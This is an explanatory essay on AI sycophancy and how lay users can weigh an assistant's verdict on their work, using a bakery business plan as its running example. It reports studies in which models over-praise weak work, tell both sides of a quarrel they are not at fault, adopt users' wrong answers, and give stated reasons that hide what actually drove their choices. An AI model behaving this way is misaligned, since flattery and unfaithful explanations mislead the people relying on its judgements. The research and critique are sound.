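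Bakery plans, like moral questions, have no answer key, so the owner of a plan should probably expect rates closer to those for moral reasoning than to those for chemistry. Praise for insight or originality was excessive far more often than praise for getting something done, so "You've completed every section" is safer to believe than "this is an unusually perceptive plan".

Praise also varied much less than it should have. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the conversations into ten groups by warranted praise. Average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but GPT-5.4's observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The 8.12 shouldn't be taken literally, because excess praise is zero whenever warranted praise exceeds observed praise, so the labels can't determine how large the gap is. The lowest group is more informative, because GPT-5.4 gave some praise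 to work that deserved almost none.

An assistant that never praised anything would get a perfect SyPr score of zero, even though its lack of praise would not help writers tell whether their work was good.

### Both sides of a quarrel

People can also receive a flattering verdict without a word of praise. ELEPHANT, the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, covers this with four measures, three of which compare models with people who answered similar requests. For each request, a reply gets a 1 if it shows the behaviour and a 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of

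(model's mark − human's mark)

over all requests. The table gives average rates for 11 models on open-ended requests for advice.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

Accepting the framing is the easiest of these to miss. If the woman asks which of two shop units to rent and the assistant carefully compares them, it has skipped the question of whether she should open a shop at all. She may reasonably take the comparison as a sign that the idea is sound.

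The human answers came from crowds, including commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Strangers online may be blunter than a good adviser, so part of the gap could be ordinary politeness. Cheng and colleagues call the crowd a pragmatic baseline and leave open how a model should ideally behave.

Their fourth measure needs no human baseline. They took 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's side. They then asked the models to judge both versions. In 48% of the pairs, the models told each party that they were not in the wrong.

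This comes close to directly testing whether a verdict depends on who is asking, because the quarrel stays the same and the narrator changes. The test is imperfect because each narrator leaves things out, and even a fair-minded friend who heard one account might excuse whoever told it. Still, a user sees only the verdict on her own version. If the assistant would also have cleared her opponent, its verdict gives her little reason to think she was right.

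### When the user's opinion is evidence

An assistant shouldn't always ignore what a user thinks. If the woman writes "I think 180 customers a day is realistic", she may have stood outside the shop and counted passers-by, so a sensible adviser would raise his estimate a little.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate this kind of reasonable updating from sycophancy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome in three conditions: with no opinion given, with the opinion of a named third person who expected the outcome, and with the same opinion from the user. The shift from the first condition to the second shows how much weight the model gives to anyone's opinion. The shift from the second to the third shows how much more weight it gives because the opinion is the user's.

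They measured the shifts in log odds, the logarithm of the odds used earlier for the word "promising". For a model that starts at 50%, the average shifts work out roughly as follows:

| Model | No opinion | Third person's opinion | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2, smallest version | 50% | 49% | 76% |

Most of GPT-4o mini's 10-point shift also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's, so a reader comparing only the first and last columns would have wrongly attributed the whole shift to sycophancy. The smallest Llama model did not shift toward a stranger's opinion but shifted heavily toward the user's.

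The separation could overstate or understate sycophancy. A user may know more about her own street than a stranger does, in which case giving her view some extra weight is justified. But mentioning a stranger's view may hint that the user shares it, so the middle column could already include some sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues tested forecasts of conversations and judgements about morals and customs, none of which is quite like marking a plan.

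The case for updating is much weaker for praise. Most people who show someone a plan think well of it, whether or not it is sound. By the reasoning used earlier for the assistant's own verdicts, "I'm really proud of this" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change the score. A count of passers-by is stronger evidence, so she would do better to report that than her confidence.

Experiments with factual questions suggest how much small changes in wording can affect assistants' answers. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would have chosen it 25% of the time.

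Claiming to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference, which would be surprising if the models were weighing evidence. Grammatical person mattered more, with agreement averaging 13.6% higher when the opinion was the user's ("I believe") than when it was somebody else's ("they believe"). The woman might therefore get a more candid reply by presenting the plan as a stranger's, though Cheng and colleagues had mixed results when they rewrote requests in the third person.

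In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) imitated students asking for help by giving five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, either alone or with a remark such as "Is it C?" or "I'm thinking it's either A or C". Mentioning the right answer raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning only wrong answers lowered it by about as much. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was affected most. GPT-4.1 was affected more than the older GPT-4o, so newer models aren't always less susceptible.

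Arvin required the models to reply with a single letter, which left them no room to reason in the answer and may have made them easier to sway. But the pattern is bad for lay users, because an assistant that behaves this way is least reliable for the people who most need it to disagree with them. The models gave better help to students who already had the right answer and worse help to students who were mistaken.

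### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already addressed flattery in an edition that predates GPT-4.5. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted a "firm sounding board" and not a "sponge that doles out praise". After the later GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged what the model was doing. A company's written rules are therefore weak evidence of how its assistant behaves, though they are some evidence of what the company wants.

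OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On the same day, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it, including its defaults on honesty and style. As described earlier, Anthropic has a copy of Claude grade practice answers against Anthropic's written account of good behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' work on graders' instructions suggests that such an account needs careful wording, since an instruction to give supportive replies could undo an instruction to give honest ones.

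The companies' own results also need checking against outside ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues note that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Both can be true, because the tests may cover different behaviour. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark based on factual disputes, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. So a claim that a model is "less sycophantic" is of little use to the woman with the plan unless it specifies that the test involved praise for people's work.

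### Praise fitted to a beginner

Even an assistant with no sycophancy could leave a lay user with the wrong idea. Such an assistant would praise each plan exactly as much as the plan and its author warrant, regardless of what the author hopes for.

In the SyPr formula, warranted praise depends on V − E, the gap between the quality of the work and what one would expect from its author. Two owners can have the same gap with very different plans:

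| Owner | Expected quality (E) | Actual quality (V) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Experienced restaurateur | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both plans warrant the same praise, and an assistant with perfect judgement might call both "really strong". The restaurateur knows what people expect of restaurateurs, so he can work out roughly how good his plan is. The beginner can't, because she would have to add E to the gap to get the quality, and she doesn't know what value the assistant used or, perhaps, that it used one. If she assumes 0.6, she will think her plan is twice as good as it is.

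The praise is accurate about how she is doing, in the same way as praise for a five-year-old's sum, and it may encourage her to keep working. But unlike the child, she is about to borrow £60,000 on the strength of her plan.

Praise fitted to a user's experience can be useful when she is deciding whether to continue learning. Many people who show someone a first attempt want to know whether they have a talent for it, and a comparison with what one would expect from a beginner addresses that question. A new baker deciding whether to keep practising would learn less from a comparison with the best baker in Paris. But this reasoning doesn't justify fitted praise for a business plan when the user is deciding whether to sign a lease, because her rent will be the same whether or not she is a beginner.

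Assistants seem to adjust their praise to a user's expected ability only sometimes. If they always did, users could learn to allow for it. On the maths, chemistry and economics questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised about 68% of replies to the users with the lowest expected ability and about 51% of replies to those with the highest, while GPT-5.4 stayed between 55% and 60% at all levels. On moral reasoning and the other open-ended tasks, expected ability made little difference to any of the models. So when the woman reads "really strong", she cannot tell from the words whether the assistant marked her as a beginner, marked her as it would anyone, or added praise because she sounded hopeful.

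## What lay users can and do infer

The assistant that called the bakery plan "really strong" may have judged it well, but the woman needs a reason to think so, one she can find without becoming an expert on business plans. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked a modern version of this question, which is how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe.

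Goldman was partly answering another philosopher, John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agreed that she usually lacks them, but argued that she may have her own reasons to think the expert has good ones. A patient who can't read a scan may still know that surgery has usually confirmed this radiologist's readings.

### Taking the assistant's word for it

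Some philosophers think a listener needs no special reason to believe what she hears. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept what someone presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it, and Richard Foley defends a similar view. Without a rule like this, people could justifiably believe very little, since few have checked the reliability of most of the people they have learned from.

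This default trust is easy to lose, though. Goldman imagines a driver in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. In Alharbi's peer-review tests, half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had never received. An author who learned this would likewise lose the default reason to believe those descriptions.

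If the woman with the plan knows that assistants often praise weak work, she also loses her default reason to believe the praise. It may still be right, but she needs some positive evidence that it is.

### What a novice can look for

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals, including formal qualifications
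- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

He had two rival experts in mind, and the woman has one assistant, but the same evidence bears on whether she should trust it.

A novice can check some statements in an expert's argument but not others. She can reread her plan to check the assistant's claim that it doesn't mention a cash reserve, but she can't tell whether the assistant is right that 180 customers a day is realistic for a side street. Catching a mistake about the reserve would give her good reason to doubt the rest of the reply. Finding no mistake would show that the assistant had processed her text accurately, which is only weak evidence for the customer forecast.

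A lay user might also judge the assistant by how well it argues. Goldman thinks that if one expert keeps rebutting a rival's points and the rival never rebuts hers, a novice may take this as an inconclusive sign that she knows more than the rival. He considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing the subject.

Fluency is even weaker evidence about an assistant. A person who can explain commercial leases clearly has probably spent some time on them, but an assistant can write clearly about almost anything. Goldman also cites Scott Brewer's point that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Training on raters' choices creates a similar incentive, because raters may choose a response for its pleasing manner.

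### When two assistants agree

Suppose she asks a second assistant, and it also likes the plan. Goldman works out when a second opinion adds anything. Let H mean that the plan is sound, X that the first assistant approves of it and Y that the second does. The likelihood ratio for both approvals together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first fraction is the evidence from the first assistant alone. The second is the evidence the other assistant adds, and it exceeds 1 only if that assistant is more likely to join in the praise when the plan is sound than when it isn't.

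Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so the second fraction is 1 and even a thousand followers add no evidence that he is right. A follower who agrees with him only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if she is equally likely to agree when he is right and when he is wrong.

The table applies this to the rough but useful assistant from the earlier example, which approves 71% of sound plans and 29% of unsound ones. If 30% of plans are sound, its approval alone raises the chance that a plan is sound to 51%. The rates for the second assistant are invented.

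| Second assistant | Approves of sound plans the first liked | Approves of unsound plans the first liked | Chance the plan is sound after both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Mostly echoes it | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| Judges independently | 71% | 29% | 72% |

If she treats an echo as an independent opinion, she will believe 72% when she should believe 54%.

Assistants from different companies are probably far from independent, since their developers train them on overlapping text by similar methods. In the test by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, none of the three models reliably scored outstanding papers above acceptable ones. This shared weakness is a reason to count a second favourable reply for less than the first, though it doesn't show that the models make the same mistakes about the same papers, and the formula depends on whether they do.

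Human experts influence one another too. Goldman says a second expert's agreement can still add evidence if she reaches the conclusion by a separate route, or if she checks the first expert's reasons for faults and finds none. A lender who reads the assistant's verdict and looks for faults in it could add evidence in the second way. Pasting the first assistant's praise into a second assistant is riskier, because the praise may influence the answer. In the experiment by Atwell and colleagues, a stranger's opinion was enough to move GPT-4o mini from 50% to about 58%.

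### Ratings, interests and track records

The closest thing an assistant has to a qualification is a good result on a public test. Qualifications are useful for judging people because human skills tend to occur together, so someone who has passed an accountancy examination can usually make sense of a bakery's accounts. That inference is less safe for an assistant. The models that took the Polish procurement examination did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part.

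Public ratings are no substitute for checking the standards behind an assistant's evaluations if the voters are also lay users. Chatbot Arena's voters, for example, tended to choose the more validating reply even when a user's claim about morals or relationships was invalid. A high rating from them may show only that the assistant pleases people who can't check its standards either.

Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to study their more promising drugs, which could explain part of the gap without bias. Still, a novice who knew only the sponsors of two conflicting reports would have some reason to prefer the nonprofit one.

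An assistant's developer also has an obvious interest in users coming back. But its competitors have the same interest, so knowing this hardly helps the woman choose between assistants.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Even in a field she doesn't understand, she can check some of a person's past answers, because some answers become checkable later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it is working again.

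A correct answer is more likely to be luck when there are only two options, "promising" and "not promising," than when there are thousands, as when a doctor chooses a medicine. If half of all plans succeed, an assistant that calls every plan "promising" will be right all five times for about 3% of users who ask it about five plans. Among a million such users, about 31,000 would see a perfect record and could tell their friends about it.

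Even a proper record may describe a model that the developer has since replaced, and the new version can be worse in important ways. Arvin found that students' suggestions swayed GPT-4.1 more than they swayed the older GPT-4o. So although Goldman argues that people trained by a proven expert are probably competent too, users can't safely assume the same of a good assistant's successor.

### Whether it takes an expert to use the evidence

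In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that Goldman's criteria are sound but that novices can't use them as he hoped. In public disputes such as the one over climate change, the side that is wrong can often produce skilled debaters, people with impressive credentials, and accusations of bias against the other side. Seeing through these would require much of the expertise a novice lacks.

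Independence among experts is one example. Scientists have to rely on one another, and a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, so some dependence is healthy. Only someone who knows the field well can distinguish it from the unhealthy kind. Levy compares a novice who tries to do this to an expert who makes pronouncements outside his own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing.

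Levy agrees that people use evidence such as credentials, but he thinks they use it to extend trust they already have. A woman who trusts her bank will tend to trust a planning tool that the bank recommends. This works well if the bank deserves her trust, but if it doesn't, the same habit leads her to other bad sources, however carefully she checks.

Levy also doesn't expect to understand how a language model functions, but he can easily see whether ChatGPT is working, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. This is true, but an assistant that gives every business plan an 8 is also working in this sense, so months of trouble-free use would provide no evidence that its scores mean anything.

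Levy's argument is strongest for long disputes in which one side deliberately obscures the evidence. He suggests that if a track record were easy to read, people would already have used it to settle the matter. That is less convincing for an assistant released a few months ago, and nobody is deliberately obscuring the evidence about bakery plans. But Levy seems right that the woman would have to trust whoever compared the assistant's scores with lenders' scores, since she can't compare hundreds of them herself. Goldman's criteria can still help her decide whether those people had something to gain from the result.

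Levy proposes improving the signals that novices see. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, trade associations and regulation partly replaced personal reputation. He thinks expert advice now needs something similar.

### Brake pads and business plans

A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy points out that comparing her experience with her friends' may not help, since they may drive differently. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. By contrast, she can judge a chair's colour before buying it and a restaurant meal after eating it.

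Users can test some of an assistant's evaluations more easily than others. A writer can test "publishable" by submitting the story. When an assistant tells someone opening a shop that "your plan is sound", the outcome is weaker evidence, because luck also affects whether the shop survives. That evaluation is much closer to a credence good, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using it.

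Criticism is even harder to check than praise. If the assistant calls the plan unsound and the woman gives up, she will never open the shop, so it can't succeed and prove the assistant wrong. Users who act on false praise may eventually discover the mistake, after heavy losses, but users who obey false criticism almost never will. Someone who judged an assistant only by what happened to people who followed its advice could therefore conclude that its criticism was always right.

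The usual worry about credence goods is that the seller will exploit the buyer's ignorance. A mechanic who inspects and replaces brakes earns more by finding a fault. An assistant's developer normally charges the same whatever the verdict, so it doesn't have that reason to prefer a particular verdict. But it does gain if the user comes back, and she will probably decide whether to do so long before she knows whether the verdict was right.

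### When deference is justified

One could respond that the woman needs a reliable assistant, not an explanation of how it works. People took aspirin sensibly for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) cites Durán and Jongsma's similar view that trust in AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and doesn't necessarily require transparency. But someone still has to establish that reliability, as doctors did for aspirin.

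If an AI system is demonstrably better than its user at some kind of judgement, she might let its verdict replace her own reasons altogether. Suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, she does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right about 86% of the time, so she will probably be wrong if she prefers her own guess.

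Lange rejects complete replacement, partly because the system may not have considered something the user knows. It may also give no sign of hesitation when it is out of its depth. On his account, the user should give a proven system's output great weight and normally defer to it, but withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system
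- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- she has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider

The last of these could matter a great deal to the woman with the plan. Suppose a favourable verdict has raised the chance that her plan is sound to 51%. She then spends a morning outside the shop and counts very few passers-by, a result four times as likely if the plan is unsound as if it is sound. If her count is independent of the verdict, the chance falls to about 21%. If she had let the verdict replace her own evidence, she would still put the chance at 51%.

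Lange concludes that few current systems meet the requirements for default deference. Some narrow medical-imaging systems come close, because they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. A general assistant that judges a bakery plan would probably fail on the first condition alone. The woman could still use its reply as one piece of evidence, but she would not be justified in deferring to it.

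A lay user can apply parts of this account without help. She knows what she left out of her request, and she will notice if a lender disagrees with the assistant. But she faces Levy's problem again when she tries to judge whether the assistant has a systematic bias.

### What people do with a flattering verdict

Experiments suggest that people are influenced by verdicts they have little reason to rely on. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that judge a user's conduct. They first tested 11 models on requests for advice, Reddit posts whose writers forum members had judged in the wrong, and descriptions of harmful actions.

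They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which sounds like a relative increase but appears to mean percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average is given as 48% higher. That would be 87% if the difference is in percentage points, but only 58% if it is a relative increase. The chart labels each bar with its difference from the human rate, and for the Reddit posts that rate was zero, so the label there can't be a relative increase.

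These rates also leave out every reply that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, this left only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 87% endorsement rate is a share of the clear replies, not of everything users proposed.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of the Reddit posts, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant for eight rounds. The table shows the difference in average ratings, on a seven-point scale, between people who got the supportive verdict and those who got the critical one.

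| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a human or AI named as the source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own quarrel, in a live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. But a full-point difference after one conversation is large.

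Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers attributed it to an AI rather than a person, but its verdict influenced them about as much either way. A user who says "I know it's only a chatbot" may therefore still end up thinking more highly of her plan.

The live experiment also shows that trust is a poor guide to the quality of a verdict. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither verdict depended on what the participant had done, so neither was evidence about it. Participants trusted the supportive assistant more, but only by 8% or 9%. In written comments, 7% of those with the supportive assistant and 8% of those with the critical one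 described it as objective or unbiased. Few participants raised the subject, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that they could tell a fixed verdict from a considered one.

Most of these participants weren't lay users in the relevant sense, because adults know the ordinary standards for how to treat a friend. In the live experiment, they also knew the facts of the quarrel better than the assistant did. The effect could be larger on people who don't know the standards, since they have less basis for questioning a verdict. But people may care more about being in the right in a quarrel than about the quality of a sales forecast, and so welcome support more readily.

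The experiments measured beliefs, trust and intentions, but not whether anyone repaired a friendship. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gaps in the table could therefore come from support raising people's opinion of themselves, criticism lowering it, or both. In the imagined quarrels, supportive replies left readers further from the forum's judgement. The real quarrels had no such judgement to compare against, so it isn't clear which group ended up closer to the truth.

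### Satisfaction and results

People may like a flattering assistant and perform no worse with it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the default version no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

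In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. In the other, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from one of the versions at least twice and then revised the emails themselves.

Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, so they seem to have disliked frankness more than they enjoyed extra flattery. The default may already have been agreeable enough, since on one benchmark it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version.

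The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. This measures what users produced rather than their opinion of the assistant, but it doesn't show that candid and flattering feedback are equally useful. With about 50 people per version, comparing two versions would reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more. The scores also came from a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which graded each email from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. If most adults can already write a decent complaint, many emails may have scored near the top, leaving little room for better feedback to raise the scores.

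For the same reason, probably few of the email writers were lay users. They may not have known the scoring scheme, which came from an English-language test, but they could judge whether a message to a shop was clear. The policy discussions were different because even experts disagree about the proposals and there was no reference judgement. Which version people talked to made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions, but those who talked to the accurate version were more likely to become less confident than those who talked to the default.

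The number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths comes closer to testing lay users who know a criterion but can't apply it. Participants understood that a rule had to fit the numbers, but they couldn't look up the right one. Batista and Griffiths also measured success directly. People did worse with an unmodified chatbot than with random examples, whereas the chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment slightly improved accuracy.

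Neither experiment asked people to accept a verdict on their own work. A closer test would give first-time shop owners an assistant's verdicts on their business plans, which lenders had already rated, and then record how much the owners were willing to borrow for the plans lenders had rated poorly.

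## Stating the standard and the reasons

People may trust a verdict less blindly if the assistant also gives them something to check. It can disclose six things:

- the criteria and their weights
- the comparison class
- the passages or facts it relied on
- what would change the verdict
- what it could not assess
- whether it softened its tone

With all six, the reply to the woman with the bakery plan might look like this. The details are imaginary.

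> As an application for a £60,000 bank loan, your plan gets 5 out of 10, and I wouldn't lend to you on it. The 8 I gave it earlier compared it with other people's first business plans. This time I scored your sales forecast 4 (40% of the weight), your cash reserve 3 (30%), your costs 8 (20%) and your experience 7 (10%). On page 4 you forecast 180 customers a day spending £4 each, which makes £720, but you use £900 a day in the cash-flow table on page 7. You don't mention a cash reserve. Your bank asks for a 12-month cash-flow forecast in its guide for new businesses, and yours covers six months. I'd raise the score to about 7 if you added a reserve of three months' rent and wages and supported the 180 with a count of passers-by. From your description of the street, I expect fewer than 150 people to walk past between 8 and 9 this Tuesday morning. I can't tell whether 180 customers is realistic,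 because I don't know what similar shops nearby sell, so I'd suggest asking someone who runs one before you sign the lease.

### What the owner can check

She can check the third paragraph in ten minutes without knowing anything about business. She rereads pages 4 and 7, multiplies 180 by £4, looks for a cash reserve and opens the bank's guide. A mistake in the paragraph would give her reason to doubt the rest of the reply. If she finds no mistake, she has confirmed faults she can fix, whatever she thinks of the score.

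The prediction about passers-by is also easy to check, and she will have the result before she signs the lease. A count of 400 would show that the assistant had badly misjudged the street, but a count below 150 would be only weak evidence that it had judged well, since most side streets may be that quiet.

The criteria and weights are harder to use. She can check that they produce 4.8, which rounds to 5, but she can't tell whether a bank would give the forecast 40% of the weight or whether her forecast deserves a 4. An assistant could also write an equally plausible list without having used it. Still, if she had never thought about a cash reserve, she now knows to ask the bank about one. If she plans to borrow from her sister instead, she can see that a bank's criteria are the wrong ones.

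She can act on the conditions for a 7 and use them to partly check the score. If she adds the reserve and the count and the plan still gets a 5, something in the first reply was wrong. A 7 would show only that the assistant was consistent.

Telling a user what the assistant couldn't assess is useful if the assistant also says what to do about it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, make this a condition of justified reliance and say a general disclaimer isn't enough. "AI can make mistakes" applies to every reply, so it doesn't help her with this one, but "ask someone who runs a similar shop" does. They also hold that the assistant should maintain the warning when questioned further. If she writes back "but 180 is fine, isn't it?", it should still say that it can't tell. Their framework is philosophical, and they haven't tested it on users.

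What an assistant says about its own tone is the hardest disclosure for a user to verify. If it says "I haven't softened this," the user has to take that on trust too. A blunt restatement of the evaluation works better, because the user can compare the two wordings and treat the harsher one as the verdict.

### Building a rubric with the assistant's help

The woman could also write down the standard herself before she asks for a score. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested software that helps people do this with a rubric, a table of criteria that describes each level of performance.

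The user describes the task, names the criteria, describes three to six levels and sets the weights. GPT-4.1 can suggest criteria or wording. It then scores the rubric against a "rubric of rubrics", which covers how well the criteria fit the task, how distinct the levels are and how clear their descriptions are. The user can click on a level to see why the rubric did or didn't reach it, and can ask for a version that would. She then applies the rubric to a piece of writing, where she can get the same explanations and rewrites, and changes the rubric if the results look wrong.

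The overall score is the sum of each criterion's weight times its level, divided by the number of levels. With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, a text gets 56 out of 100. The lowest possible score is 20, so 56 is slightly below the middle of the scale. A user who assumes that the scale starts at zero would think 56 is slightly above the middle.

In the main experiment, 48 university students revised argumentative essays of about 200 words that had scored about 60 out of 100. Each student revised one essay alone, two with feedback and then another alone. The researchers randomly assigned 16 students to each of three kinds of feedback:

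- an overall score with general comments
- a score with a read-only rubric, which showed the level for each criterion but no reasons
- iRULER, which added reasons for each level and suggested revisions for reaching a higher one

Students in the first two groups could ask a chatbot for suggestions. The students revised the first and last essays alone. The table shows the average gain in points with feedback, and how much more the students improved the last essay than the first.

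| Feedback | Gain with feedback | Extra gain when working alone |
|---|---|---|
| General comments | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| Read-only rubric | 23.8 | 6.3 |
| iRULER | 30.8 | 9.7 |

iRULER clearly beat general comments on both measures. Its lead over the read-only rubric is less certain. In the essays revised with feedback, it was significant when GPT-4.1 scored without the rubric but not when it scored with the rubric, as in the table. For the essays revised alone, it was the other way round.

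The gains with feedback don't show how much the reasons helped, because iRULER also offered ready-made revisions at a click. Some of the gain therefore comes from GPT-4.1's writing, which GPT-4.1 then scored. The essays that students revised alone are better evidence that they had learned something about the standard, though the last one came only minutes after the feedback.

Two experienced English tutors rated 96 of the essays without knowing which feedback the students had received. Bai and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and larger disagreements count more. Agreement between the tutors' total scores and the rubric-based totals was 0.88, which makes it less likely that students had merely learned to get high scores from the model. On a separate set of 640 essays by learners of English, agreement with expert scores was lower, at 0.68.

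Agreement on single criteria was weaker. The model's agreement with the two tutors was 0.73 for language use, 0.66 for vocabulary, 0.58 for organisation and 0.53 for content. It was lowest on content, which matters most in a business plan.

Another 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch for social media adverts and student speeches. The final rubrics scored 86.3 for people who used iRULER, 79.7 for those with the read-only feedback and 78.4 for those with general comments. A model also produced these scores, but this time no experts checked them. People rated the read-only feedback as the least correct, so levels without reasons may annoy users more than they inform them.

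Six people built a rubric, applied it and revised it, going back about twice on average. One noticed that his "organisation" criterion was also affecting grammar, and narrowed it. A user who sees only a total would probably never find that sort of mistake. Another participant found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time.

Most students in the main experiment already knew rubrics and wrote fluent English, so they could often recognise a better sentence. The owner of the bakery plan could add "realistic sales forecast" to a rubric, but GPT-4.1 would still score only what she wrote about her customers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs outside evidence to judge whether a claim is true.

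### When the stated criteria are not the ones applied

The main objection to disclosure is that it could make the woman more confident without giving her better grounds. This objection depends on three claims: an assistant may state criteria that didn't determine its verdict, a lay user can't tell when this has happened, and reasons make people more likely to accept a verdict whether or not it is right.

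There is good evidence that stated and applied criteria can differ. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on language models as judges. They report that models often replace the definition they are given for a criterion with their own interpretation. They also report that models confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and give some criteria more weight than others without saying so. An assistant that made these errors with the bakery plan might mark down the sales forecast because it was clumsily written, and the forecast's stated weight of 40% might have little to do with its actual effect on the score.

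Asking a model for its reasoning can bring its scores closer to human ones. But according to Chehbouni and colleagues, the studies that showed this never tested whether the reasoning reflected how the model had reached its score.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested the gap directly. They asked six models to choose the better text in each of a series of pairs and give a short reason. Some pairs were answers to factual questions and others were pieces of creative writing. They labelled one text as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. If a model ignored the dates, it would choose the same text both times.

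With GPT-4o, the "2025" label made a factual answer 30 percentage points more likely to win, yet none of the model's reasons mentioned the date. With Claude 3 Haiku, the effect on creative writing was 71 points, and again no reason mentioned the date. On factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, and the label shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points, respectively. On creative writing, the label shifted both models' choices by about 30 points, but Gemma 3 never mentioned the date and Qwen3 did so 5% of the time. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of two models, also found that "new" labels influenced verdicts.

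A date can be a fair reason to prefer one scientific explanation to another, but then the model should have included it in its stated reasons. The models are also old now. The required format put the choice before the reason, so the models probably chose first and justified the choice afterwards. Models that reason before choosing might do better.

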